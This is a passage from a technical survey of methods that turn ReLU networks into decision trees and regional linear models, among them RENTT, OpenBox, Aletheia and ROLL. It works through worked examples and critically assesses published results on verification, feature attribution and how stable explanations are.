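The smaller trees matter because a proof about a controller has to cover many time steps. The most direct method gives the solver one copy of the controller for every step. Each copy of a network adds a variable for every hidden neuron and either/or conditions for its ReLU, while a copy of the tree adds only conditions on the inputs. Chang and colleagues tried this on the car with a one-neuron network and its three-leaf tree. Verifying the network took more than 60,000 seconds (about 17 hours) once the horizon exceeded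 38 steps, while the tree could be verified up to 64 steps within that time. For pole balancing, no controller in either form could be verified beyond 10 steps within the same time.

A more modest method calculates, one or two steps at a time, a rectangle that contains every state the system could have reached. It handled 200 steps for the car and 25 for the pole, though the rectangles may be larger than necessary. The speed-ups described earlier, which were much larger for the car than for the pole, come from this method. An exact tree saves some verification time on small controllers, but the gain is slight for the four-variable pole problem, and the underlying difficulty remains.

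### Merging leaves and sharing subtrees

Pruning leaves one leaf per region, but some of those leaves may hold the same formula and can be merged. In the example network, four of the six regions give y = −1, so there are only three different formulas. When an input crosses a neuron's boundary, the output formula changes by the neuron's own formula times the total weight of all active paths from that neuron to the output. In a trained network, this total is almost never exactly zero unless later neurons that are off block every path. Switching neuron 2 in the example has no effect wherever neuron 3 is off. In a wide network, some later neuron is usually on, so merging should save less. It saves more when only the class matters, because all leaves with the same class become identical.

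Schlüter and colleagues also merge whole subtrees, and call the resulting decision diagrams "typed affine decision structures". Their software uses heuristics to search for equivalent parts. Merging usually shrinks the tree less than it does for digital circuits, where every path tests the same fixed set of input bits and identical subtrees are common. In a ReLU network, a later neuron's tests on two different paths almost never coincide. In the worst case, the diagram still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

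The diagrams make it possible to calculate with networks. Subtracting one diagram from another gives a third, whose leaves are all zero exactly when the two networks compute the same function. Where the networks differ, the leaves give the difference. But the sizes can multiply, so two diagrams with a thousand nodes each may produce one with a million. It is therefore worth some effort to make the diagrams small before combining them.

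Training can also add pieces that the task does not require. Schlüter and colleagues used a continuous version of exclusive-or as their test problem. The function |x1 − x2| solves it with two linear pieces. A network with two hidden neurons can compute that function exactly, but training never produced that solution. Only a much bigger network came close to the specification, and an exact diagram has to reproduce every unnecessary bend in the function that network learned. The reductions in this section cannot remove those bends because they preserve the function. Removing them would take a different network or an approximation.

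The documentation page *affinitree 0.20.1* on docs.rs describes a Rust library that builds trees from linear and ReLU layers, removes paths that no input can follow, and draws the resulting tree.

### Restricting the tree to part of the input space

Many questions concern only the inputs close to a given one, such as whether a small change to an image can alter its class. The tree then needs to cover only a box around that image. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023) adds the sides of the box as tests at the top of the tree and prunes everything outside. If the class is the same throughout the box, the structure shrinks to a single node.

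They tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. With this many inputs, direct conversion worked only for quite small networks, even inside a box. They therefore compressed each image to a few numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. They then trained networks with five layers of 10 neurons on those numbers.

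When each image was represented by two numbers, the structure for a box around one "9" had 51 nodes and revealed a nearly identical image that the network classified as a "5". With six numbers per image, the structure for the same kind of box around a "1" had about 4,600 nodes. The two cases use different images and networks, so the ninetyfold increase is only a rough guide to the effect of adding four inputs.

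Compressing the input to two numbers gave 46% accuracy, and compressing it to six gave about 74%, compared with 91% for a network that reads all the pixels. Reducing the inputs only tenfold kept accuracy at 90%, but that leaves nearly 80 inputs, and Nolte and colleagues report no tree for a network with that many. Their method makes networks verifiable mainly by replacing them with different ones. They defend this by arguing that a network has no merit beyond its predictive accuracy, which is reasonable for a new system but doesn't help someone who must explain a network already in use.

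Converting the network only on a two-dimensional slice of the input space, such as the plane through three images, also limits the number of regions without altering the network. The formula for d = 2 then applies regardless of the number of pixels, so a first layer of 64 neurons cuts the slice into at most 2,081 pieces. *Towards formal explainability* proposes using such slices to draw a network's actual decision boundaries. The drawing is exact on the plane but doesn't show the boundaries elsewhere in the input space, where almost all possible images lie.

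### Building only the branches that data reach

RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), the software of Monke and colleagues, uses data to decide which branches to build:

1. It runs the training examples through the network and records which activation patterns occur up to the current layer.
2. For each recorded pattern it calculates the effective weights of the next layer and adds a node to the tree. Patterns that no example produced get no node.
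3. It repeats this for every layer, and writes the output formula at the end of each path.

The tree can therefore never have more leaves than training examples. The Iris data set, used in the tests, contains 150 flowers, so its tree has at most 150 leaves however many neurons the network has. Extra neurons lengthen the paths and may separate examples that used to share a path, but they cannot double the tree's width.

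Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with EC-DT, the algorithm that builds the full tree first, on three small classification data sets. For every network size they trained ten models and ran each conversion five times. They then fitted a power law, cost = a · N^b, to the results for the larger networks and extended it to 10,000 hidden neurons, a size at which neither program ran:

| | RENTT | EC-DT |
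|---|---|---|
| Exponent b for running time | 1.3 to 1.5 | 18.9 to 19.0 |
| Exponent b for memory | 1.7 to 1.9 | 8.6 to 8.7 |
| Extrapolated time | about 3 to 30 minutes | about 10^57 seconds |
| Extrapolated memory | 31 to 630 GB | 2 to 4 × 10^23 GB |

The extrapolated running times in the EC-DT column are enormous but still far too small. In EC-DT's published timings, the running time roughly doubles with each added neuron, and no power law describes that growth. On log-log plots like those of Monke and colleagues, a doubling curve has a slope of about 0.69 times the number of neurons, so one would measure an exponent of 19 near 27 neurons. At 10,000 neurons the slope would be almost 7,000, and the actual running time in seconds would have about 3,000 digits.

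RENTT's own figures are more believable, because a power law can describe how its tree grows. But they are still extrapolations from small tables of data, and the tests ran on a machine with 96 GB of memory. Each node stores a matrix of effective weights with one column per input, so images would need much more memory. Monke and colleagues call memory the most critical bottleneck, and their program so far converts only fully connected networks.

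The two programs' trees also differ in coverage. EC-DT's tree covers every region of the network, while RENTT's covers only the patterns that occurred in the data used to build it, so in general RENTT's tree is not an exact rewriting of the network. If all the training examples for the example network had x1 < x2, the tree would contain only the patterns 000 and 010, both with y = −1, and the root would have no "on" branch for the input (2, −1).

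The tree gives no answer for such an input until the program adds the missing path, whereas a surrogate might give a wrong answer. Calculating the path requires the original weights, so anyone who uses the tree must also keep the network. Monke and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that the program could instead remove only the branches that no input could ever reach. That would make the tree exact for every input again, but it would use much more time and memory.

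How often a new input has an activation pattern missing from the tree depends on the network and on where its inputs come from. One can estimate this by counting how many held-out inputs have a pattern already in the tree. If nearly every training example has its own pattern, most new inputs will need a new path, and the tree is little more than a list of formulas for the training examples.

At the other extreme, Monke and colleagues found that some of their networks reduced to a single linear model on the data, which suggests that a simpler model would have worked as well. Each node also records how many examples passed through it, so the tree can be used to find regions where the network learned from very little data. Monke and colleagues propose collecting more examples in those regions.

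## Reading off the linear model of each region

Anyone who knows an input's activation pattern can calculate the exact linear model for its region by multiplying matrices, without building a tree. Interpreting the model's weights is harder, and researchers have made some claims about them that are stronger than the mathematics supports.

### The closed formula

Multiplying out the layer-by-layer calculation from the tree conversion gives a single formula. Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W1, W2 and W3, and biases b1, b2 and b3. Let D1 and D2 be the diagonal 0/1 matrices for the two layers' on/off patterns. The regional linear model is then

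weights = W3·D2·W2·D1·W1

constant = W3·D2·W2·D1·b1 + W3·D2·b2 + b3.

A bias passes through every later layer, so b1 has the longest product in front of it. Deeper networks have longer products and more bias terms. Sudjianto and colleagues prove the general version for ReLU. Chu and colleagues allow any piecewise linear activation function. In their version, the slope of the current piece replaces the 0 or 1, and any offset of that piece contributes to the constant.

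In the example network, W1 has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), b1 is (0, −2), W2 is (1, −1), b2 is −1, W3 is 2 and b3 is −1. For the pattern 101, D1 has 1 and 0 on its diagonal and D2 is 1. W2·D1 is (1, 0), multiplying it by W1 gives (1, −1), and multiplying that by W3·D2 = 2 gives the weights (2, −2). The constant is 2·0 + 2·(−1) − 1 = −3, so the region's linear model is y = 2x1 − 2x2 − 3, as before.

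With all three neurons on, W2·W1 is (0, −2), the weights are (0, −4) and the constant is 2·2 − 2 − 1 = 1, so y = 1 − 4x2. In the other four regions neuron 3 is off, so D2 is zero and only b3 remains, giving y = −1.

For a single input, it is even quicker to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input variable. Its entries are the weights, and the software that trains networks already calculates gradients in one backward pass. Subtracting the weighted inputs from the output gives the constant. At (2, −1) the output is 3 and the weighted inputs add up to 2·2 + (−2)·(−1) = 6, so the constant is −3. Researchers were plotting such gradients over images, as "saliency maps", years before OpenBox, and Chu and colleagues cite that work. The regional view adds the constant and the exact boundaries within which the gradient stays the same.

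In each region, a network with several classes has one row of weights per class. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the class outputs, so adding the same numbers to every row would not change any prediction. To explain why the network labels a picture "coat" and not "pullover", one should subtract the "pullover" row from the "coat" row, because a single row can mislead.

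### OpenBox

OpenBox, the method of Chu and colleagues, explains a prediction in two ways. The *decision features* are the effective weights of the class outputs, and they explain the prediction within the region. The *boundary features* are the effective weights of the hidden neurons whose switching bounds the region, and they explain why the input belongs to that region. OpenBox removes the many redundant conditions, which come from neurons whose boundaries never touch the region. For the pattern 101 in the example network, the condition for neuron 1 is redundant, which leaves the boundary features (1, 1) from neuron 2 and (1, −1) from neuron 3.

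The algorithm goes through the training examples one by one:

1. Run the example through the network and record its activation pattern.
2. If the pattern is new, calculate its regional linear model and its boundary conditions, and add them to the list.
3. If a later input has a pattern that is missing from the list, add it in the same way.

For a fixed set of hidden layers, the running time grows in proportion to the number of examples times the number of input variables. Like RENTT's tree, the list covers only regions that contain data.

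Chu and colleagues first tried OpenBox on 20,000 points in the plane, using a network with 22 hidden neurons in layers of 4, 16 and 2. They found 266 activation patterns out of 2^22, or about 4.2 million, and attribute the low number to correlations between neurons in successive layers. With only two inputs, though, geometry rules out nearly all the patterns. Multiplying the limits for the three layers gives at most 11 × 137 × 4 = 6,028 regions, which makes 266 less surprising.

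### Weights as pictures

The other experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One network classified images as ankle boots or bags, which is easy, and another classified them as coats or pullovers, a harder task. Each network had 784 inputs and 10 hidden neurons. On the training images, Chu and colleagues counted 78 activation patterns for boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers, out of a possible 1,024.

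Because each weight belongs to a pixel, a regional model can be drawn as a picture. For boots and bags, the most heavily weighted pixels lie at the ankle and heel of the boot and in the upper left corner of the bag. For coats and pullovers the picture is cluttered and hard to read. Chu and colleagues therefore also trained networks under constraints that keep all weights non-negative and push many of them to zero. In the resulting pictures the coat's collar and breast and the pullover's shoulders stand out clearly, at least to the authors, who judged this by eye. The numbers of patterns fell to 3 and 18. The constraints cost the networks almost no accuracy on test images:

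| Model | Boots or bags | Coats or pullovers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.7% | 83.9% |
| Logistic regression, constrained | 77.6% | 69.8% |
| Network | 99.9% | 86.8% |
| Network, constrained | 99.9% | 86.7% |

The poor results of constrained logistic regression (a single linear model whose output is converted to a probability) are weak evidence about the value of several regions. That model has one weight per pixel, so if all its weights are non-negative, a bright pixel can only count in favour of one class. Swapping the two classes raised its accuracy to 98.9% and 79.1%. The constrained network has a row of non-negative weights for each class, and the difference between two such rows can have either sign.

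One region of the constrained coat-and-pullover network held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its linear model classified 89.4% of them correctly. Even if this model got the other 126 images wrong, it would still be right on 88% of the whole training set, compared with 84.7% for ordinary logistic regression. A better linear classifier therefore existed than the one logistic regression found. These results do not support the "divide and conquer" explanation given by Chu and colleagues, in which the network moves a few awkward images into other regions to make the rest easier to separate. For this task the network was close to a single, well-chosen linear model, and for boots and bags one region held all but 12 of the 8,000 images.

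### Comparing the weights with LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is a widely used method for explaining a single prediction of any model. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Chu and colleagues compared it with OpenBox on only 600 test images per task, because LIME was too slow to process the full test sets in 24 hours. OpenBox's predictions matched the network's on every image, as they must. LIME's differed somewhat from the network's for boots and bags and greatly for coats and pullovers, and some of its "probabilities" fell outside 0 to 1. OpenBox also gave similar images more similar weights than LIME did.

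Chu and colleagues also ran a more informative test of whether the weights identify pixels that matter. For each image, they set a few of the most heavily weighted pixels to zero and measured how much the constrained network's prediction changed. Choosing pixels by OpenBox's weights changed the probability more on average, and flipped more labels, than choosing them by LIME's. The gap was wider for boots and bags. The network's probabilities for those images are nearly all 0 or 1, so small alterations to an image barely change the output and LIME has little variation to fit.

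They also used the weights to examine mistakes. The network classified a coat with a scattered mosaic pattern as a pullover because the bright patches fell on more of the pullover's pixels than the coat's. It classified a pullover with a white collar, white breast and dark shoulders as a coat, and a boot that was bright in the upper left corner as a bag. These explanations are plausible and easy to check against the pictures, but there are only four, and nobody tested whether they help to repair a network.

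### Recovering a regional model through an API

OpenBox needs the network's weights, which companies that sell predictions online usually keep private. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) presents a successor, OpenAPI, that needs only predictions. It gets the model's predictions for several slightly altered versions of the input, then solves a system of linear equations with more equations than unknowns.

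The example network shows why this can work. Suppose the service returns the probability p of "yes", which is the sigmoid of y. Then ln(p/(1 − p)) equals y, and within one region y = a·x1 + b·x2 + c, where a, b and c are unknown. Queries at (2, −1), (2.1, −1) and (2, −0.9) give y = 3, 3.2 and 2.8, so a = 2, b = −2 and c = −3.

An extra query checks whether all the points came from the same region. At (2.1, −0.9), the formula and the network both give 3. At (2, 0.25), the formula gives 0.5 but the network gives 0, because neuron 2 has switched on. When the equations contradict one another like this, one can try again with points closer to the original input.

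For d input variables and two classes, the method needs at least d + 2 predictions, or 786 for a Fashion-MNIST image. The predictions must also be precise, because the logarithm is useless if the service rounds a probability to 1.00.

### Aletheia's plots and importance scores

A network with hundreds of regions has too many linear models to read one by one. Sudjianto and colleagues developed a Python toolkit, Aletheia, partly to summarise them. In their tests, a network with four hidden layers of 40 neurons had 530 regions containing training data on a simple problem of two concentric circles. The same design had 7,423 regions on credit data from the scoring company FICO, with only about 7,900 training examples.

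The toolkit's *profile plot* shows one input variable at a time. Each region has a short line whose slope is the variable's weight in that region, shifted so that its average over the region's examples is zero. If all the lines slope upwards, the output rises with that variable wherever there are data. A *parallel coordinate plot* shows all the variables together. Each variable has a vertical axis, and each region has a zigzag line connecting its weights. If a variable's weights are positive in some regions and negative in others, its effect is curved or depends on other variables.

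Sudjianto and colleagues suggest dropping a variable if most of its weights are near zero. This is risky when the cases that matter fall in the few regions where its weight is large. Their plots also leave out regions with a single example or a single class, which made up about 98% of the regions on the FICO data.

To rank the variables, Aletheia calculates a *joint importance*. It squares a variable's weight in each region, multiplies by the number of training examples there, and adds up the results. It does the same for the constant, then divides each total by the sum of them all. Suppose the example network had 100 training examples, with 30 in the region where y = 2x1 − 2x2 − 3, 10 where y = 1 − 4x2, and 60 where y = −1. Then

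- x1 scores 30·2² = 120, or 16%
- x2 scores 30·2² + 10·4² = 280, or 38%
- the constant scores 30·3² + 10·1² + 60·1² = 340, or 46%.

Squaring the weights prevents positive and negative ones from cancelling, but it makes the score very sensitive to units. Recording x1 in tenths, so that 2 becomes 20, would divide its weight by ten and its score by a hundred without changing any prediction. The variables need a common scale for the ranking to be meaningful.

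Aletheia also reports p-values and confidence intervals, which statisticians use to judge whether a weight could be due to chance. In one part of the circles data, the weight of x1 is 4.36, with a 95% interval from 2.80 to 5.92. These figures describe new linear models that Aletheia fits to the data after merging similar neighbouring regions, not the network itself. The network's own weights in each region are calculated exactly from its parameters, so they have no sampling error as a description of the network. The intervals for the new models are probably too narrow, because the same data were used to choose the merged regions and to fit the weights, and the usual formulas don't account for the choice of regions.

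### The home-lending network

Sudjianto and colleagues' main example is their home-lending network, which predicts whether a loan will default. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021) explains that US supervisors expect banks to check the "conceptual soundness" of their models, including whether each variable has the effect that people in the business would expect. Under guidance from August 2021, bank examiners should also consider whether a bank's own ratings of its AI models take explainability into account.

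The data were 16,000 residential mortgage records from 2004 to 2014, half of them defaults. The network had two hidden layers of five neurons and classified 75.8% of the test cases correctly. Its training data fell into 62 regions, the largest with 2,303 examples. The two most important variables were the borrower's current credit score and the forecast ratio of the loan to the value of the house. In the profile plots, the predicted risk of default decreases as the credit score rises and increases with the loan-to-value ratio, as a lender would expect.

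This check is useful, and it would have been harder to make without the regional models. But it is fairly easy to pass, because a plain logistic regression would very likely show the same two slopes. The signs of less important variables are harder to judge. The data include both the current and original credit scores, and both the forecast and original loan-to-value ratios. When two variables move together, a model can give one too much weight and the other too little, or even the wrong sign, and still predict well.

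The constants need correcting before anyone uses them to estimate actual risk. Only about 1% of the original records were defaults, so training on a sample split equally between defaults and non-defaults raises the constant in every region by about ln 99, or 4.6, but in theory leaves the weights unchanged.

Sudjianto and Zhang also recommend training with a penalty on the weights, so that there are fewer regions to read. On the circles problem, the earlier network had 530 regions, while the one trained with the penalty had little more than ten nontrivial regions.

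### Effects and contributions in RENTT

Monke and colleagues explain a prediction with two numbers per variable, taken from the leaf its input reaches in RENTT's tree. The *feature effect* is the effective weight, which is how much the output changes if the variable rises by one unit within the region. The *feature contribution* is the weight times the variable's value. For the input (2, −1) in the example network, x1 has effect 2 and contribution 2·2 = 4, while x2 has effect −2 and contribution −2·(−1) = 2. The contributions and the constant −3 add up to the output, 4 + 2 − 3 = 3.

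For a whole region, RENTT averages the absolute contributions of the region's examples and reports their direction separately. For the whole network, it averages the regional results and counts every region equally, so a region with one example has as much influence as a region with a thousand. Aletheia's joint importance avoids this problem by counting examples. RENTT's global effect is an average of the signed weights, which can cancel. For a network that computes y = |x| with one region on each side of zero, the weights are −1 and 1. Their average is 0, which wrongly suggests that x has no effect.

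### The dispute over "ground truth"

Monke and colleagues call these values "ground truth" and judge three other methods, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), BreakDown and LIME, by how closely they agree with them. SHAP and BreakDown both start from the model's average prediction. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the difference between the average and the actual prediction among the variables. BreakDown fixes the variables one after another at the input's values and records how the average prediction changes each time.

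The first test was a network trained on y = |x|, which it learned almost perfectly. RENTT recovered the weights −1 and 1. SHAP and BreakDown gave the same curve as RENTT's contributions, but 0.5 lower throughout, because they start from the average prediction, 0.5, and RENTT starts from the regional constant, 0. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that this offset dominates the measured difference, but they keep it because they regard the starting point as part of each method's explanation. That is a fair reason to report the offset, but it means the comparison mostly reflects the different starting points.

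For a function that is linear everywhere, RENTT's contribution is the weight times x, and SHAP's is the weight times (x − the average of x). Both use the exact weight, but they explain the output relative to different baselines. Suppose a typical input to the example network is (1.5, −1), where the output is 2. At (2, −1) the output is 3, and x1 accounts for the whole difference because x2 is unchanged. RENTT's contributions at (2, −1) are 4 for x1 and 2 for x2, because it measures both variables from zero.

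A feature's contribution, its weight times its value, depends on where its scale places zero, which is often arbitrary. For example, a model might predict 0.1 times the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 20 °C, the temperature contributes 2. Rewritten for Fahrenheit, the same model has a weight of about 0.056 and a constant of about −1.78. At 68 °F, which is the same temperature, the prediction is still 2, but the temperature contributes 3.78.

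Another difficulty is that, in a network with several regions, zero may lie in a different region from the input. The example's decomposition starts from the constant −3, but the network outputs −1 at (0, 0) and never outputs less than −1.

The second test function was y = 4x1 + x2 + 0.001x3. RENTT again recovered the weight 4. Monke and colleagues also tried two methods for whole models, Shapley Effects and SAGE, which measure how much each variable adds to the variation of the output or to the accuracy of its prediction. For independent inputs with equal spread, that contribution grows with the square of the weight, so x1 should score 16 times as much as x2. The Shapley Effects were about 0.057 and 0.0034, a ratio of roughly 17. Monke and colleagues concluded that both methods greatly underestimate the variables' importance and exaggerate the lead of x1, but the Shapley Effects are about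 right for what they measure.

On real data, Monke and colleagues report large gaps between RENTT's scores and those of the three local methods. They divide the typical difference between two methods' scores by the average size of the scores. This relative error ran from about 150% to 550% for predicting quantities, and from about 1,700% to 10,400% for predicting classes. Much of the error for classes probably comes from a difference in scale. RENTT calculates contributions to the outputs before softmax, which have no upper limit, while the other methods usually explain probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. On a forest-cover data set, for example, RENTT's average contribution for elevation was 183.7.

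Monke and colleagues also applied each method twice, once to the network and once to the equivalent tree. The relative error between BreakDown's two sets of scores was usually below 5% when the models predicted quantities and below 0.001% on the one two-class problem, but above 200% on three data sets with several classes. They count this against the existing methods. But BreakDown uses only a model's outputs, so two models with identical outputs should receive identical scores, apart from sampling and rounding. The gaps above 200% suggest that the two models' outputs were passed to BreakDown in different forms, for instance as probabilities in one case and unscaled outputs in the other.

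Rankings of the variables are a better basis for comparison because a change of scale does not affect them. On five of the eight data sets with several variables, including the artificial linear one, RENTT's overall ranking largely agreed with those of Shapley Effects and SAGE. On the other three, agreement was weak or worse. For California house prices, RENTT ranks longitude and latitude above median income, while SAGE ranks income first. Along the Californian coast, longitude falls as latitude rises, so their large contributions can partly offset each other, and adding up their absolute values hides this. SAGE's ranking is the better guide to which variable the predictions depend on most, though neither ranking is wrong about the network.

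RENTT's clearest advantage is speed. Once the tree is built, RENTT explains a data set in a few hundredths of a second, between 300 and 7,500 times faster than the three local methods. However, a backward pass through the original network gives the same weights without the tree, and multiplying them by the input gives the same contributions. This calculation has long been known as "gradient times input".

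## Checking how far a region's explanation holds

A regional linear model is exact up to the region's boundary, but a short step across that boundary can change every weight. In the example network, the inputs (1.9, 0) and (2.1, 0) lie on either side of the line x1 + x2 = 2, where neuron 2 switches on:

| | (1.9, 0) | (2.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern | 101 | 111 |
| Regional linear model | 2x1 − 2x2 − 3 | 1 − 4x2 |
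| Output y | 0.8 | 1 |
| Contribution of x1 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Constant | −3 | 1 |

The output barely moves and the class stays "yes". But x1's contribution, its weight times its value, falls from 3.8 to 0, and the constant rises to compensate. The first input alone would suggest that x1 drives the output, while the second alone would suggest that x1 is irrelevant.

### Why the weights can jump

ReLU is continuous, so when neuron 2 switches on, its output grows from zero and the network's output doesn't jump. But ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, which abruptly changes the linear model's weights, because those weights are slopes. The formulas on the two sides of the boundary differ by 2(x1 + x2 − 2), a multiple of neuron 2's own formula, so the difference is zero on the boundary and grows with distance from it.

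The weights therefore change by −2 times (1, 1). This changes how the output responds to movement across the boundary, but not along it. For example, raising x1 by 0.1 and lowering x2 by 0.1 is a movement along the boundary, and it adds 0.4 to the output in both models.

### The margin and its certificate

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, give a simple formula for the margin, the distance from an input to the nearest boundary of its region. For each hidden neuron, divide the absolute value of z by the length of the neuron's effective weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). The margin is the smallest result. At (1.9, 0) the three neurons give

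- neuron 1: 1.9 / √2 ≈ 1.34
- neuron 2: 0.1 / √2 ≈ 0.07
- neuron 3: 0.9 / √2 ≈ 0.64

so the margin is about 0.07. At (2, −1), the input from the earlier sections, it is about 0.71, ten times as large.

Each result is the ordinary distance from the input to a flat boundary. A ball around the input fits inside the region exactly when no boundary is nearer than the ball's radius. The margin is therefore a certificate, a guarantee that every input within that distance has the same regional linear model. Redundant conditions don't change the margin, because a boundary that never touches the region cannot be nearer than the nearest one that does. If a neuron's effective weights are all zero, it cannot switch while the earlier layers keep their pattern, so the calculation can skip it.

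The formula uses the effective weights of every hidden neuron, and a separate backward pass for each would be slow. Lee and colleagues instead fix the switches, which makes the whole network linear. They then run it on an input of all zeros and on one input per variable, with that variable set to 1 and the rest to 0. Subtracting the all-zeros result from each of the others gives all the weights. For neuron 2, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give −2, −1 and −1, so its weights are (1, 1).

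The certificate can greatly understate how far the output formula holds, since the formula may be the same on both sides of a boundary. At (0.5, 1.4) the margin is again 0.07, the distance to the boundary where neuron 2 switches on, but neuron 3 is off there and y stays at −1 for a distance of 1.34. The margin also depends on the units of the variables and on the worst direction. Stating how far each variable can move alone is often more useful. At (1.9, 0) the formula 2x1 − 2x2 − 3 holds for x1 between 1 and 2 if x2 stays fixed, and for any x2 up to 0.1 if x1 stays fixed.

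The region's non-redundant inequalities describe its extent completely. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, add the condition for the predicted class and offer this list as an explanation of the decision. For (1.9, 0) the list is x1 + x2 ≤ 2 and x1 − x2 > 1.5. It is accurate, but only the second inequality is a reason for the class "yes". The first only marks where the region's linear formula stops applying, and the class is still "yes" beyond that boundary at (2.1, 0). To explain why the network did not choose another class, their method moves through neighbouring regions, switching one neuron at a time, until it finds one that contains that class.

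For images, the list of inequalities that defines a region is far too long to read. In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) needed 4,640 inequalities to describe one region of a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Finding the redundant inequalities requires solving a linear programme for each one.

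### Measurements of instability

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used the gradient and two related methods to rank the pixels in each of 512 correctly classified photographs by importance. They then randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 300 of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Deliberately chosen changes had a larger effect. In one photograph of a lorry, they shifted the emphasis to a cloud above it.

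Such changes are hard to find by searching a ReLU network directly. The weights are constant inside a region, so small steps don't reveal which direction would change them. Ghorbani and colleagues searched on a copy of the network with a smooth activation function, then confirmed that the altered images also worked on the original.

The figure for random changes somewhat exaggerates the problem, because counting the top 1,000 pixels is a strict test. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes altered small patches of the importance maps but left their overall shape largely intact.

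In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) measure instability by searching the neighbourhood of an input for the point that maximises the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input. In one example, two almost indistinguishable photographs of a bull mastiff had predicted probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 but very different gradient maps. LIME and SHAP, which use only a model's outputs, were generally less stable than gradient-based methods, so using them instead of a region's exact weights does not solve the problem.

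For the weights of a ReLU network, this ratio has no upper limit when the neighbourhood contains a boundary where the weights change. Between (1.9, 0) and (2.1, 0), the weights change by (−2, −2), a length of 2.83, over a distance of 0.2, so the ratio is about 14. Between (1.999, 0) and (2.001, 0), the ratio is about 1,400. The size of the change in the weights is a better measure, because the ratio depends mainly on how close to the boundary the search gets.

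Zhang and Wu took 1,000 test digits and moved away from each in 100 random directions, chosen so that the current region's class scores stayed constant. In each new region, they compared the weights that separate the two most probable classes with the corresponding weights at the starting point. The weights mostly pointed in similar directions, so moving to another region often changes the explanation only slightly. Batch normalisation reduced the similarity a little, and they cite earlier work in which it fell rapidly as networks got deeper.

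They also found that a region can be much longer than it is wide. For each class, they located the point in a test digit's region where the network gives that class the highest probability. In networks trained without batch normalisation or dropout, the farthest of these points was on average 24 to 26 units from the digit, compared with 56 units between opposite corners of the input space. The formula can therefore hold far from the digit in some directions even when the margin is tiny.

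### Regions with too little data

Aletheia, the toolkit of Sudjianto and colleagues, checks whether a region contains enough data to support its linear model. They consider the model unreliable if the region has only one training example or one class. One example cannot confirm a slope, because many slopes would fit it equally well, although other data constrain the slopes indirectly because all regions share the network's parameters. Regions with a single example or class made up 84.9% of the regions in the network for the two-circles problem and 52.9% in a network for Boston house prices. In the much smaller home-lending network, 14 of the 62 regions were of this kind.

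The toolkit also applies each regional model to the whole training set and measures its predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On the circles problem, the largest region's model scored 0.74 on its 62 examples but 0.50 on all the data, as one would expect for a short piece of a curved border. In the home-lending network, by contrast, the largest region's model scored 0.83 on all the data, nearly as much as the full network's 0.85. Most of that network's other regions therefore add very little, which is a reason to merge them.

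### Training for wider regions

The obvious way to enlarge the regions is to reward large margins during training. But the margin depends only on the nearest boundary and involves a division, which makes it hard to optimise. Lee and colleagues therefore replace it with an easier penalty and call the method ROLL (robust local linearity). For each training example they add to the usual loss

λ · average over hidden neurons of [ (length of effective weights)² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|) ],

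where λ and C set the strength of the penalty. The first term shortens the effective weights and the second pushes z away from zero, and both changes increase the ratio in the margin formula. With C = 1, neuron 2 adds 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 to the sum at (1.9, 0). Simply rescaling the neuron would not help. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function and the margin unchanged. It would remove the 0.9 but raise the 2 to 200.

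On MNIST, with a four-layer network, they obtained these results:

| Training | Test accuracy | Regions containing the 10,000 test images | Median margin | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| ROLL | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 0.107 |
| ROLL, stronger penalty | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 | 0.435 |

The median margin grew about fifteenfold with no measurable loss of accuracy, and about fiftyfold with a loss of one percentage point. The margins are still very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by one grey level, which nobody could see, moves an image by about 0.11. This distance exceeds the largest margin in the first two networks and is nearly four times the median margin in the third.

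The penalty increased the time per training step from 1.3 milliseconds to 27, or to 312 if ordinary backward passes computed the weights. Estimating the penalty from three randomly chosen pixels reduced the time to 3 milliseconds, with comparable accuracy and margins.

The method helped less on large images. Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on Caltech-256 photographs, each with about 270,000 input values. Calculating margins took too much computation, so they searched near each of 1,024 test images for the largest change in the gradient. ROLL reduced the median of these changes by only 6%, from 1,118 to 1,047, with almost the same accuracy. Part of that reduction may come from smaller gradients overall, since the measure is not relative to the gradient's size. In either network, only about 40 of the 1,024 images with the most distorted gradients changed their predicted label,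 which agrees with Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that explanations can change while predictions do not.

Training a network to have wider regions produces regional models that still match its output exactly in every region. But the training creates a new network, so it cannot help explain one already in use.

### Merging regions with similar weights

Aletheia can simplify an existing network's list of linear models in four steps:

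1. Represent each region by the average of its training examples and link it to its nearest neighbours.
2. Join linked regions whose weights and constants are similar, until a chosen number of groups remains.
3. Add any group with fewer than about 30 examples to the nearest large group.
4. Fit a new linear model to the training data in each group.

Sudjianto and colleagues repeated this 100 times on four data sets. The scores are averages on test data:

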